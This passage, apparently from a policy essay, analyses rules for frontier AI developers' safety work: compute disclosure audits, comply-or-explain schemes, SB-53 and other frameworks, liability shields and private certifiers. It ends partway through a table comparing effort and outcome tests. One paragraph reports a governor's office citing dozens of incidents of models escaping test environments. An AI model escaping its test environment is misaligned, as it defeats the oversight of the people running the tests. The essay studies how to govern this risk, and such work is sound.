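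Lifland recommends *verified compute allocation disclosure*, the procedure of logs, published totals and outside audits that Dean and Larsen describe. The log of a research job would also list any other jobs or AI agents it started. For work done by a finished model, the company would log which account used the model and how much text it processed, and would keep the transcript unless the user had an agreement that forbids this. Idle chips need their own category, or a company could hide work on machines it called spare.

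In the example disclosure, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research, 4% to other research and 4% to classifiers that screen for misuse. Another 7% is idle, and most of the rest serves customers. Each report would also include a random sample of perhaps 30 other projects, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. It would estimate the error and list any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve.

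Dean and Larsen want companies to first include the disclosures in the safety frameworks that SB-53 requires. Later, companies should report in financial filings or under a dedicated law, where false statements carry heavier penalties. Executives might still lie, or staff might conspire without their knowledge. Managers could also stay technically honest while moving research to another company's chips or stretching the definition of harmless work.

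Dean and Larsen would add further measures to their basic method to counter such attacks. They estimate about 6% error with those measures, but nobody has yet run such a system against a determined company.

An error of that size would do more damage to an effort floor than to a ceiling. If the error is 6% of all compute, the developer in the running example could misreport 60 of its 1,000 units. A ceiling meant to cut capabilities research from 660 units to 200 would still achieve 400 of the intended 460-unit cut. A floor meant to raise safety work from 80 units to 200 could lose half of the increase. If the error is instead 6% of the reported safety work, the developer could fake only 12 units, and the floor would still achieve 108 of the intended 120-unit increase.

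The proposed categories also suit a ceiling better than a floor. Dean and Larsen divide research into capabilities and everything else, and "everything else" can include projects unrelated to safety. Even if all of it counted, the example company's other research and misuse classifiers would use only 8% of its compute, short of a 20% floor. Companies would report a more useful figure under SB 27, whose monthly reports would show how much compute goes to safety and how much to capabilities, with independent evaluators checking the numbers.

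## Comply-or-explain rules

A fixed minimum share of safety spending applies equally to developers with good and bad reasons for spending less. A comply-or-explain rule is meant to treat them differently by letting a company depart from the standard if it publishes its reason. Those who read the reason may or may not act on it.

The effect of a comply-or-explain rule depends almost entirely on how readers respond to a company's explanation. Shareholders can vote out directors or sell their shares, and customers can leave. A regulator may have the power to reject the explanation and order the company to meet the standard. If nobody reacts, the company can depart from the standard just by writing a short explanation.

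### Thirty years of the British code

Britain has the longest record with such rules. In 1992, after a series of corporate scandals, a committee under Sir Adrian Cadbury published a code for company boards, which later committees extended into today's UK Corporate Governance Code. Its provisions have included separating the jobs of chair and chief executive. A company may depart from any provision, but the UK Listing Rules then require it to disclose the departure, as Flockhart notes in *Corporate reporting FRC guidance on comply or explain reporting*. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which maintains the code, leaves shareholders to judge the reasons.

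Faure-Grimaud, Arcot and Bruno (2005), in *Corporate Governance in the UK*, studied 245 large listed non-financial companies from December 1998 to June 2004. They compared each available annual report with eight provisions of the 1998 version of the code. Average compliance rose from 76.7% to 91.4%, with the largest increases on provisions where the 1998 code went beyond the Cadbury code. The share of companies meeting the provision on directors' contracts, which called for notice periods of a year or less, rose from 35% to 80%. Companies clearly moved towards a standard they were free to ignore, but the study has no comparison group, so some of this might have happened anyway.

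Their explanations were much worse. Companies gave no reason for 17% of departures, which broke the one firm duty they had. Roughly six in ten departures had an explanation too general to justify anything, and roughly two in ten had one that referred to the company's own circumstances. GlaxoSmithKline gave a specific reason for keeping longer contracts for its directors, arguing that the contracts helped to protect its intellectual property. Reuters merely wrote that it considered a senior independent director "to be unnecessary at present". The count of good explanations is generous, because the researchers did not assess whether the specific reasons made business sense. The journal version, *Corporate governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2010), also reports frequent use of standard explanations.

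Shareholders seem to have paid little attention to companies' explanations. Most companies kept the same weak explanation for years and then switched straight to full compliance, which suggests that any pressure on them was to comply, not to explain better. The supermarket chain Morrisons departed from six of the eight provisions and had no non-executive directors. Its shareholders apparently accepted this while the company did well. In July 2004, after taking over a rival, Morrisons issued the first profit warning in its 106-year history. Under pressure from shareholders, it appointed its first non-executive director the following March. If an AI developer's bad result were a catastrophe, its critics could not count on a similar chance to press for changes afterwards.

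The explanations did contain useful information. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues found that shares in companies that complied or gave specific reasons for not complying returned about 5% a year more than shares in companies whose reasons were vague or missing. The gap was over 12% after adjusting for company size and the ratio of book value to market value. They concluded that poor explanations can be a sign of poor governance, and that investors had not noticed this. The size of the gap is doubtful because the comparison does not adjust for momentum, the tendency of rising shares to keep rising. Still, a regulator with few inspectors could use weak explanations to decide which companies to inspect first.

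They also proposed comparing the number of specific explanations with the number of missing ones as a rough test of whether flexibility is worth having. Missing explanations were more common for three of the eight provisions. Two of those provisions covered the share of non-executive directors on the board and their independence. At least 95% of companies already met these two, so the researchers thought little would be lost by making them compulsory.

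Later reviews suggest that the problem has eased but persists. The FRC's chairman, quoted by Hinks (2015) in *More scrutiny on the way for 'comply or explain'*, said that 94% of companies met all, or all but one or two, of the provisions in 2014. FM magazine's *UK FRC* reported that a later review still found unexplained departures and boilerplate. In November 2025 the FRC (2025) said that companies were increasingly giving clear and specific reasons.

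The FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026) found that, a year later, 39 of the 100 companies in its sample departed from at least one provision, up from 25, and that the quality of their explanations was "inconsistent". The comparison is rough because this was the first review against a revised code and the first to assess small companies separately. Small companies departed slightly more often. The FRC also found that companies too often reported what their boards had discussed or decided without explaining what changed as a result. Developers could easily do the same when they report on their safety work.

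In March the FRC (2026) complained that investors and their advisers regard departures with suspicion, so companies declare full compliance even where another arrangement would suit them better. A comply-or-explain rule can therefore fail because readers ignore companies' explanations or because they punish departures whatever the explanation.

Investors are also a poor choice of reader for explanations about AI safety. Shareholders lose money when a board is badly run, but in the running example they might gain if the developer gave an explanation instead of doing 120 units of safety work and sold the compute to customers. Most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people who own no shares in the company.

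### A regulator as the reader in the European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, the Code of Practice serves as the stated standard, and a regulator judges the explanation. A developer that declines to sign the Code, as Meta has, must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission", according to the Act as quoted by Kodama and Chen. The European Commission's guidelines suggest a gap analysis, in which the developer compares its own measures with the Code's and explains how its measures meet the Act's requirements.

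For example, the Code recommends giving outside evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before release, along with adequate compute and staff. A developer outside the Code might offer ten days and twice the staff, and argue that this is just as good. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers, would have to decide whether it is. This is easier than judging a whole safety case, because the Office can compare the offer with the Code's recommendation, but it takes some of the same expertise.

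Explaining also burdens the developer more than signing. According to the guidelines, developers outside the Code may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. This gives developers some motive to sign unless they have a strong reason not to. The Act also allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Enforcement was due to begin only in August, so the Commission has had little time to show how strictly it will judge an explanation.

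### Frameworks that developers write themselves

California, New York and Illinois instead require the developer to write its own standard and follow it. An analysis of California's SB-53 for the California Assembly noted that the bill prescribed no particular standards and only required developers to explain their approach. According to the bill summary in the California Legislature's *Cal SB53 artificial intelligence models large developers*, the framework must describe the developer's approach to incorporating national and international standards and industry best practices. A developer could presumably meet this duty by describing a standard and saying why it does not use it.

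In July 2025, California's legislators added a duty for developers to hire an outside evaluator, but they removed it before the final vote, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by a Washington think tank. The final law only requires developers to disclose whether they used one. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, treats outside evaluators the same way, although it requires more detailed frameworks than California does and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of 15 days. Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires outside evaluation, under SB 315.

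A law of this kind rewards vague promises. The example developer risks a fine if its framework promises 20% and it falls short, but it can carry on as before if the framework promises only "appropriate resources". More cautious lawyers will therefore draft a framework that commits the developer to less.

Enforcement of California's SB 53 also depends on someone noticing a breach. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. It predicts that the state will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The law does protect whistleblowers from retaliation. It also requires large developers to send the state summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from their internal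 use of models, but the developers write these summaries themselves.

### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues, mostly at the non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria that they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best of the twelve frameworks on every criterion.

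| Area | Median score | Score if a company copied every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The last column suggests that a typical company could triple its score without inventing new practices. The gap is widest in governance, where companies can borrow practices from older industries. Yet seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero. In risk analysis, even the best practices combined score only 39%, perhaps because nobody has developed the methods yet.

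The benchmark comes from an earlier proposal for AI risk management, and the companies never agreed to meet it. Scoring also involves judgment, and a company may do more than it writes down. This last limitation matters less under SB-53 because the written text determines what the state can enforce. A developer can stop even excellent safety work without breaking its framework if the framework doesn't mention that work.

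### Lowering one's own standard

A developer that sets its own standard can also change it. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* so that it could relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as it publicly acknowledged doing so. The next month Anthropic narrowed the security standard in its own policy to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders, about a week before it first applied that standard to a model. Either change may have been sensible. For example, a company might reasonably decide that it cannot stop a determined insider and that promising to do so would be dishonest. But in each case the company deciding whether to lower the standard would also benefit from lowering it.

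Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification, and that outsiders cannot easily tell a legitimate revision from a retreat when a company publishes no record of its changes. Several frameworks also measure risk relative to competitors. If each company may match its laxest rival, all of them can end up with lower standards even though none chose to be the first to lower them. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* asserts that each of the three leading developers has "walked back or worked around" its own commitments in the past two years, but it doesn't list the cases.

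SB-53 deals with part of this problem. A large developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. This is the closest the law comes to a comply-or-explain rule, because the old framework serves as the standard and the developer has to explain why it is departing from it. But the state has no power to reject the justification. In the running example, a developer that had promised 20% could cut its promise to 8%, publish a paragraph about changing research priorities, and stay within the law.

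Defenders of these laws reply that the laws are meant to produce knowledge. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned after vetoing a stricter bill, recommends a "trust but verify" approach. Singer and Phillips-Robins's *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (2025) describes SB-53 as a blueprint for transparency that generates evidence. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

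*Trust but Verify*, a report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, gives the fullest statement of this view. They write that legislatures face a dilemma, because acting early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB-53 is meant to ease this dilemma by making companies disclose what they know and letting public bodies check it. They argue that its success depends on choices California is still making, including which companies the law covers, how detailed the frameworks must be and how officials sort through incident reports.

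Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also accept that the law is incomplete, and say California will need stronger capacity to evaluate models, fuller reports of serious incidents and a way to address the possibility of AI fully automating AI research. They view the law more favourably than ARI did, mainly because they judge it as a first step, whereas ARI judged it as a possible national standard. Several contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law. One writer now works at the California office that receives the incident reports, another works at Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers is at OpenAI.

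The reply would be stronger if disclosure had visibly led to better rules. Firmer rules may be coming. On November 18, 2026, less than 14 months after SB-53 became law, California recommended that the state, not the companies, set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout development (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Mowshowitz also expects AB 1, which would strengthen SB-53, to pass in similar form.

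However, the governor's office linked its recommendations to dozens of incidents in which models escaped from test environments and to the prospect of self-improving AI. It did not mention officials learning anything from published frameworks. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, argues that companies' risk reports consistently underestimate threats and omit important incidents, and would rather force companies to accept outside evaluators. Disclosure may still have helped, since lawmakers can more easily strengthen a framework requirement than invent one. But the timing alone does not show that lawmakers learned what to require from the frameworks.

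### Federal minimums beneath the frameworks

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes to keep self-written frameworks and put a federal minimum beneath them. It would apply to developers that have trained a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, or started to, and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each would publish a framework covering five areas of risk:

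- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats
- offensive cyber capability
- automated AI research
- harmful manipulation
- autonomy, including loss of control

For each area, the developer would state how it tests for the risk, which results would require it to act, and when it would notify the government. A federal regulator would decide what counts as adequate and review the minimum at fixed intervals.

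The proposal separates two checks that SB-53 does not clearly distinguish. *Compliance assurance* tests whether a developer follows its framework, and *adequacy assurance* tests whether the framework meets the federal minimum. A developer with a vague framework could pass the first and fail the second. Government examiners would do both at first. Accredited private verifiers might later share the compliance work, and the government might eventually assign one of the two verifiers for each area of risk. ARI would never let private firms judge adequacy, which it regards as a public policy decision.

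Under the blueprint, the regulator could change technical requirements as the science improved but could never accept a lower margin of safety than in the previous cycle. This would stop developers from retreating to lower margins, which they can do today. It may also discourage them from showing that a stronger measure is feasible, because the regulator could then raise the minimum for everyone. A developer that already used the measure might welcome this, since its rivals would have to catch up, but one that could adopt it only at great cost would have a reason not to reveal that it was feasible.

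If a danger emerged faster than the standards could address it, senior officials could order an immediate halt to a model's development or use. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. Companies that met the federal rules would also satisfy equivalent or weaker state rules, but states could set stricter ones. The scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

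ARI's proposal sets a standing minimum for the content of frameworks, but no minimum effort, such as a share of compute, money or staff. The regulator might require such a share as part of an adequate framework. Otherwise, a developer could pass with 80 units of safety work if its tests, thresholds and safeguards met the standards.

### Drafting a safety share with reasons

No law seems to apply comply or explain to the amount of safety work itself. A draft could borrow from the best explanations in the FRC's latest review, which set out why another approach was appropriate, what risks it carried, what the company was doing about them and whether the arrangement was temporary:

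> A developer shall devote at least 20% of its compute to safety work each year. If it falls short, it shall publish within 30 days:
>
> 1. the share it reached, confirmed by an outside auditor
> 2. the specific circumstances that justify the shortfall
> 3. the risks that result and what it is doing about them
> 4. the date by which it will reach 20%, or why it should not have to
>
> The regulator shall accept or reject the explanation within 60 days. After a rejection, the developer shall do twice the missing work in the following year, in addition to that year's 20%.

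The example developer is 120 units short. Let *S* be the shortfall, *e* the cost of writing an explanation, *q* the chance that the reader rejects it and *L* what a rejection costs the developer. Explaining is cheaper than complying when

*e* + *q* × *L* < *S*.

If an explanation takes 2 units to prepare, the result depends heavily on who reads the explanation. The figure for the loss from bad publicity is a guess.

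| Reader and response to a bad explanation | Cost of rejection | Complying is cheaper if the chance of rejection exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reacts | 0 units | Explaining is always cheaper |
| Customers and recruits go elsewhere | 40 units | Explaining is always cheaper |
| Regulator orders the missing work | 120 units | 98% |
| Regulator orders twice the missing work | 240 units | 49% |
| Regulator orders three times the missing work | 360 units | 33% |

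If the regulator can only order a developer to do the work it skipped, the rule hardly deters anyone, because a developer whose explanation is rejected is barely worse off than if it had complied at the start. Requiring double the work makes the developer's choice depend on how good its reason is. Suppose the regulator rejects 60% of bad explanations and 10% of good ones. A developer with a bad reason expects to lose 146 units by explaining, so it will comply and lose 120. A developer with a good reason expects to lose only 26 by explaining, so it will explain. But if the regulator rejects only 40% of bad explanations, a developer with a bad reason expects to lose 98 units by explaining, so it will also explain.

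The developer's other option is to relabel capabilities work as safety work, which could save it all 120 units under a plain floor. If nobody reacts to explanations, the developer can save 118 by honestly reporting 8%, so it has almost nothing to gain from lying. A weak rule could therefore produce fairly honest figures while changing little else. A stricter regulator gives the developer more reason both to do the work and to fake it. British companies that declare full compliance to avoid suspicion are a milder example of such faking. A legislature could start with the weak rule to learn what developers really spend, then add the power to reject explanations once auditors can reliably classify the work.

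The regulator would also need to decide which reasons to accept. It should reject "Our competitors spend less", because every developer could cite the others. A developer might point to an accepted safety case, but if the regulator always accepted that reason, the rule would become an outcome safe harbor, with the same risk of false acceptance. Another developer might explain that its compute doubled in October, faster than it could hire people to use a fifth of the new chips well. That would be a good reason until it had time to hire them.

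Faure-Grimaud and colleagues point out that the British corporate governance code could be compulsory without penalising companies whose good reasons for not complying were predictable, if it included written exceptions such as a grace period. Comply or explain is worth the extra trouble only when good reasons arise that nobody could have listed in advance. Such reasons seem to have been rare among British companies. Of the companies that stopped complying with a provision, the researchers found only one that gave a specific reason for a lasting change. Frontier AI changes much faster than the work of a company board, so unforeseen good reasons should be more common there, but so should convincing excuses that a regulator has never seen before.

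## Safety effort as a defence against liability for harm

A liability defence protects a developer that followed a recognised safety process from paying for some or all of the harm it causes. The defence applies after something has gone wrong, whereas a developer that explains its missing safety work is asking a regulator to excuse it beforehand. A liability defence is also the opposite of an outcome safe harbor, which excuses a lack of effort when the result is good.

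In the United States, people who suffer harm can usually sue for negligence. They have to prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. A legislature can help the defendant to different degrees:

- **Full immunity** ends the claim however careless the developer was, as long as it qualifies for the protection.
- **An affirmative defence** requires the developer to prove certain facts, such as that it followed a named framework. If it does, it wins even if the claimant has proved everything else.
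- **A rebuttable presumption of reasonable care** makes the court start by assuming that the developer was careful, but lets the claimant produce evidence that it was not.

How much protection a developer gets depends more on what each side has to prove than on what the rule is called. An affirmative defence is close to immunity if the developer only has to prove that it holds a certificate. A presumption that the developer took reasonable care may change very little, because the claimant in a negligence case already has to prove carelessness. It helps the developer mainly when the law requires unusually strong evidence to overcome it.

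### Why economists combine rules with liability

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared safety rules that apply before harm with liability that applies after it. Liability works better when companies know more than regulators about their own risks, because each company can choose precautions that suit its case. Liability is also cheaper to run, since courts act only when someone sues. Regulation works better when a company could not pay for the harm it might cause, or when it would probably escape a lawsuit.

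Frontier AI fits both descriptions, and Shavell's formal model from the same year covers such mixed cases. In the model, the regulator cannot see how dangerous each company is, so it sets one minimum level of safety effort for all of them, and some companies would not pay in full for the harm they cause. It is then generally best to combine the minimum with liability, and to set it lower than the regulator would if nobody could sue. The minimum raises the effort of companies that have little to fear from lawsuits, and liability leads the most dangerous companies to exceed it. Shavell opposed letting compliance with the minimum block lawsuits, because no company would then have a reason to do more.

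Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, reached a similar conclusion from a different starting point. In their model, companies do not know how much care a court will demand. If the uncertainty is small, a company may take more care than it should, because a little extra care greatly reduces its chance of being held liable. If the uncertainty is large, extra care reduces that chance only slightly, and the company takes too little. A minimum standard prevents too little care, but not too much. Here too, the best minimum is lower than it would be without liability.

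### What immunity does to the example developer

Suppose a serious accident would do harm worth 4,000 units of compute, and more safety work makes it less likely:

| Safety work | Chance of an accident per year | Expected harm | Work plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20% | 800 | 880 |
| 200 | 10% | 400 | 600 |
| 350 | 5% | 200 | 550 |
| 500 | 4% | 160 | 660 |

The total is lowest at 350 units. A developer that expects to pay for all the harm will choose that level, because moving from 200 to 350 costs it 150 units and saves it 200 in damages. If 200 units of work earn full immunity, the same developer stops at 200, because more work would add to its costs without reducing its damages. Expected harm is then 400 units instead of 200, and the victims bear all of it.

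However, few developers would expect to pay for all the losses their models cause. Victims might be unable to show that a model caused their losses, or the developer might go bankrupt. The next table shows how much safety work the developer chooses as its expected share of those losses changes.

| Share of the harm it expects to pay | No immunity | Immunity for 200 units | Immunity for 350 units | Compulsory 200 units, no immunity |
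|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 80 | 80 | 200 |
| 25% | 80 | 200 | 80 | 200 |
| 50% | 200 | 200 | 350 | 200 |
| 100% | 350 | 200 | 350 | 350 |

Offering immunity in exchange for 200 units of safety work increases that work only when the developer expects to pay between 15% and 30% of the harm. In that range, it fears lawsuits enough to want immunity, but not enough to do 200 units without it. Below 15% it doesn't do enough to qualify, and above 75% immunity makes it do less. A compulsory minimum that leaves liability in place, which both economic models support, does at least as well in every row of the table. The main reason to offer immunity instead is that a legislature may lack the votes for a compulsory rule.

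Raising the standard for immunity to 350 units of work produces the best level of work in the bottom two rows and beats the compulsory minimum in one of them. But whoever sets the standard has to know that 350 is right for this developer, and a developer that expects to pay for only a quarter of the harm will not join the scheme.

A presumption of reasonable care has a smaller effect. If it cuts the expected share from 100% to 80% for a developer that does at least 200 units, the developer still chooses 350. If it cuts the share to 60%, the developer drops to 200.

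The top row is the most relevant to catastrophes. A company worth $100 billion that did $1 trillion of harm could pay at most 10% of it, even if it lost every lawsuit. Liability would then provide little deterrence for immunity to remove. Immunity matters much more for accidents that a developer could afford to pay for.

### State laws that reward a recognised process

Ohio passed an influential law of this kind for data breaches in 2018. Its Data Protection Act gives a business an affirmative defence against tort (civil wrong) claims that its poor security led to a breach. To qualify, the business must have a written security programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). What is reasonable depends on the company's size and resources, the sensitivity of its data and the cost of security tools.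 When a framework changes, the business has a year to update its programme.

The defence does not cover breach of contract. The Act says that it does not create a minimum standard, so a business can ignore the frameworks and risk being sued without the defence. The Act remains in force. Utah passed a similar defence in 2021. Connecticut passed a weaker law the same year, which protected compliant businesses only from punitive damages.

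Texas applied the idea to AI in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 1, 2026. The Act bans developing or deploying AI with certain intentions, such as encouraging self-harm or discriminating unlawfully. Only the attorney general can enforce it. A company escapes liability if it discovers its own violation through feedback, through testing that includes simulated attacks, or through an internal review. If it relies on an internal review, it must also substantially comply with NIST's risk management profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. Complying with a framework without discovering the violation is not enough. The defence does not extend to private lawsuits under other laws.

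Colorado went further and then reversed course. Its 2024 law required reasonable care to prevent AI from discriminating in important decisions, such as hiring and lending. A company had an affirmative defence if it could prove that it had found and fixed the violation and otherwise complied with NIST's AI framework and an international standard, ISO 42001, or with an equivalent. The defence and a separate presumption of reasonable care applied only in lawsuits by the attorney general (Colorado General Assembly, 2024).

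Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14, 2026, about six weeks before the old law's postponed start date. The replacement removes both the presumption and the affirmative defences (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026). Under *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), compliance "is not a defense" to breaking any other law. Courts will divide fault between the developer and the company using its system, and a developer is liable for discrimination only when the customer used the system as intended or advertised. The attorney general must offer 60 days to fix a violation where a fix seems possible, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. This requirement expires in 2030.

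Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026), a law firm's comparison, argues that the loss of the defences matters less than it seems. The new law mostly requires specific notices and human reviews, so companies have less need for a defence to show that they were careful enough. This suggests that process defences are most valuable where the duty is vague, and a duty to take reasonable care against catastrophic AI risk would be very vague.

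The statute replacing the Colorado AI Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The attorney general has said that enforcement will not begin until the state finishes writing the detailed rules.

### Certified private regulators

In April 2025 Dean Ball, a policy researcher who advised the White House on AI, proposed a larger bargain in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. A government commission would license several private bodies to write safety standards. Developers could choose a body, undergo its yearly audits and receive a certificate covering the whole company. In return, nobody could sue certified developers in tort over harm that customers caused by misusing their models.

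Ball compares developers with telephone companies, which do not compensate victims of phone fraud. The comparison is weaker for a model that supplies the expertise for a crime, because a telephone line only carries what the criminals already know.

A reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent developer would lose the protection. Developers would also remain liable if a model harmed people after escaping during testing, or through the developer's own use of it. Ball also suggests that the protection could stop at some level of damage, such as $500 million, or turn into a presumption of reasonable care above it. With that limit, the immunity would cover roughly the harms that large developers could afford to pay for, which are also the harms that liability deters best.

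California was considering a broader defence against liability at the time. Under the March 2025 version of Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, the attorney general would have licensed private bodies to certify AI models and applications. A certificate would have been an affirmative defence to claims for injury and property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis of the bill, called this "near total immunity".

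The committee's analysis gives the example of a company that buys certified self-driving software, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the developer or the company. Businesses using certified systems would also have a reason not to look for dangers, since a court might treat what they knew as evidence of intent.

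Consumer lawyers opposed the bill, but so did the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet. The Chamber objected to undefined terms such as "heightened care", and both groups disliked the exclusion of industry from the certifying bodies. They opposed the bill even though it offered near-total immunity, so the immunity may attract fewer companies than its advocates expect. However, trade groups also represent many companies that would never need a certificate. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier itself and thought only a handful of organisations would qualify.

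McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a presumption of due care, which a claimant could overcome with any admissible evidence the court found contrary to it. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) confirms that the May version contained a presumption. By July 2026 the bill had become a plan for voluntary audit standards. The provisions listed in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) include no protection from lawsuits. AI safety groups supported this version, but technology trade groups still opposed it.

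Governor Newsom signed the final version of SB 813 on September 9, 2026. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to set requirements for "independent verification organizations". No company has to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The Consumer Attorneys of California argued in 2025 that companies could already cite compliance with good standards as evidence of care, so this clause may change little in court.

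| Law or proposal | Protection for following the process | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio, 2018 | Affirmative defence to tort claims over data breaches | In force |
| Texas, 2025 | No liability to the attorney general for violations the company finds itself | In force |
| Colorado, 2024 | Affirmative defence and presumption, only against the attorney general | Replaced in May 2026 |
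| Colorado, 2026 | None, apart from a 60-day chance to fix some violations | Due to start January 1, 2027 |
| SB 813, March 2025 version | Near-total immunity for certified systems | Abandoned |
| SB 813 as signed | A court may consider the audit | Law, with agency rules due by 2028 |
| Ball's proposal | Immunity for customers' misuse | Not enacted |

### Certainty, deterrence and lenient certifiers

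Supporters of shields value certainty because a developer that knows in advance what a court will accept can plan its safety work and avoid the errors that Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson describe. The promise of a shield may also persuade developers to accept audits that a legislature cannot make compulsory. Ball adds that private bodies could keep up with the technology better than a government agency, and that a single powerful regulator would attract lobbying from every industry that AI threatens.

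Opponents reply that a certified developer has little reason to look for new dangers. They also expect certifiers to compete by being lenient. If one certifier demands 350 units of safety work, another demands 200 and both certificates give full immunity, the example developer can do 150 fewer units of work by choosing the second. Private building certifiers in New Zealand faced the same pressure to be lenient.

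California's final law lets the audited company pay its auditor but forbids fees that depend on the result. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, although a strict auditor can still lose next year's contract. Dropping the immunity probably helps more. When an audit is only evidence, a victim's lawyer can argue that it was careless, so a developer gains less from finding a lenient auditor.

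Ball answers that if a certifier lost its licence, its clients would lose their protection. Developers would then have a reason to avoid careless certifiers. But the country has only about five frontier developers, and a government might hesitate to revoke a licence if doing so would expose two or three of them to lawsuits at once. The government could instead require each certifier to deposit money that it would forfeit if it had approved a system carelessly.

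Insurers could also check developers, since they would pay the damages. Trout proposes compulsory insurance for catastrophic AI risks, preferably through one specialised insurer that the developers own together. This would also help cover harm that a company couldn't afford to pay for itself. But a developer with full immunity has no liability to insure, so a legislature that grants immunity gives up this check as well. Insurers also aren't always strict, and Trout notes that critics have found some underpricing risks to win customers or encouraging superficial compliance.

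There seems to be no good evidence on whether Ohio's defence has improved security. Colorado replaced its defence before it could show results, and the Texas law is less than a year old. Medicine offers better evidence on how liability affects behaviour. American soldiers cannot sue over negligent treatment in military hospitals, although their families can. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) uses this difference and finds suggestive evidence that immunity cut spending on hospital stays by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. Some care doctors provide for fear of lawsuits therefore seems to be wasted.

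That result supports the case for shields, but it may not carry over to AI. Doctors answer to licensing boards and know a good deal about which treatments work, whereas AI developers are still working out which safety measures do. An earlier study by Frakes, *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior* (2013), found that the gap between state and national treatment rates shrank by 30 to 50% in states that began to judge doctors by national instead of local standards.

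If AI developers respond in the same way, the content of the recognised standard will matter a great deal. NIST's AI framework describes how to identify and manage risks but leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept. A developer could follow it carefully and still release a system that most people would consider too dangerous.

Amodei opposed a liability shield in the November 2026 essay that set out Anthropic's principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the passage and agrees with it: "Simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability." Amodei wants companies to pay in proportion to their fault when they fail to take reasonable care, and he considers liability insufficient without regulation. Shavell recommended essentially the same combination.

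The position is somewhat credible because Anthropic could be among the companies that have to pay. But a company that already does more than the law requires would also benefit if its rivals could not avoid liability by meeting only the minimum. Under Amodei's rule, a careful developer would still owe nothing for an accident, and its audits could help prove it was careful. The rule is close to the law California signed in September and very different from the bill McNerney first proposed.

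## Whether a combination adds up strengths or loopholes

A court that treats an audit as evidence can weigh a developer's effort and results together. A pass-or-fail rule is less flexible because the legislature has to decide in advance what happens to a developer that passes one test and fails the other. If the rule requires only one pass, that developer gets through, but a mistaken pass on either test is enough to clear a developer that should have failed. If the rule requires both, the developer is stopped, but a mistaken failure on either test is enough to block one that should have passed.

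### Two tests that make mistakes

Suppose, using invented rates, that an effort test passes 30% of unsafe developers and wrongly holds up 25% of safe ones, while an outcome test passes 20% of unsafe developers and wrongly holds up 10% of safe ones. Suppose also that the errors are independent, so an error by one test about a developer doesn't change the chance that the other test is wrong about it too.

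An unsafe developer fails an either-or rule only if it fails both tests. The chance of that is 70% × 80%, or 56%, so 44% pass. Under a both-and rule, it must pass both tests, and the chance of that is 30% × 20%, or 6%. The figures for safe developers are calculated the same way.

| Rule | Unsafe developers that pass | Safe developers held up |
|---|---|---|
| Effort test alone | 30% | 25% |
| Outcome test alone | 20% | 10% |
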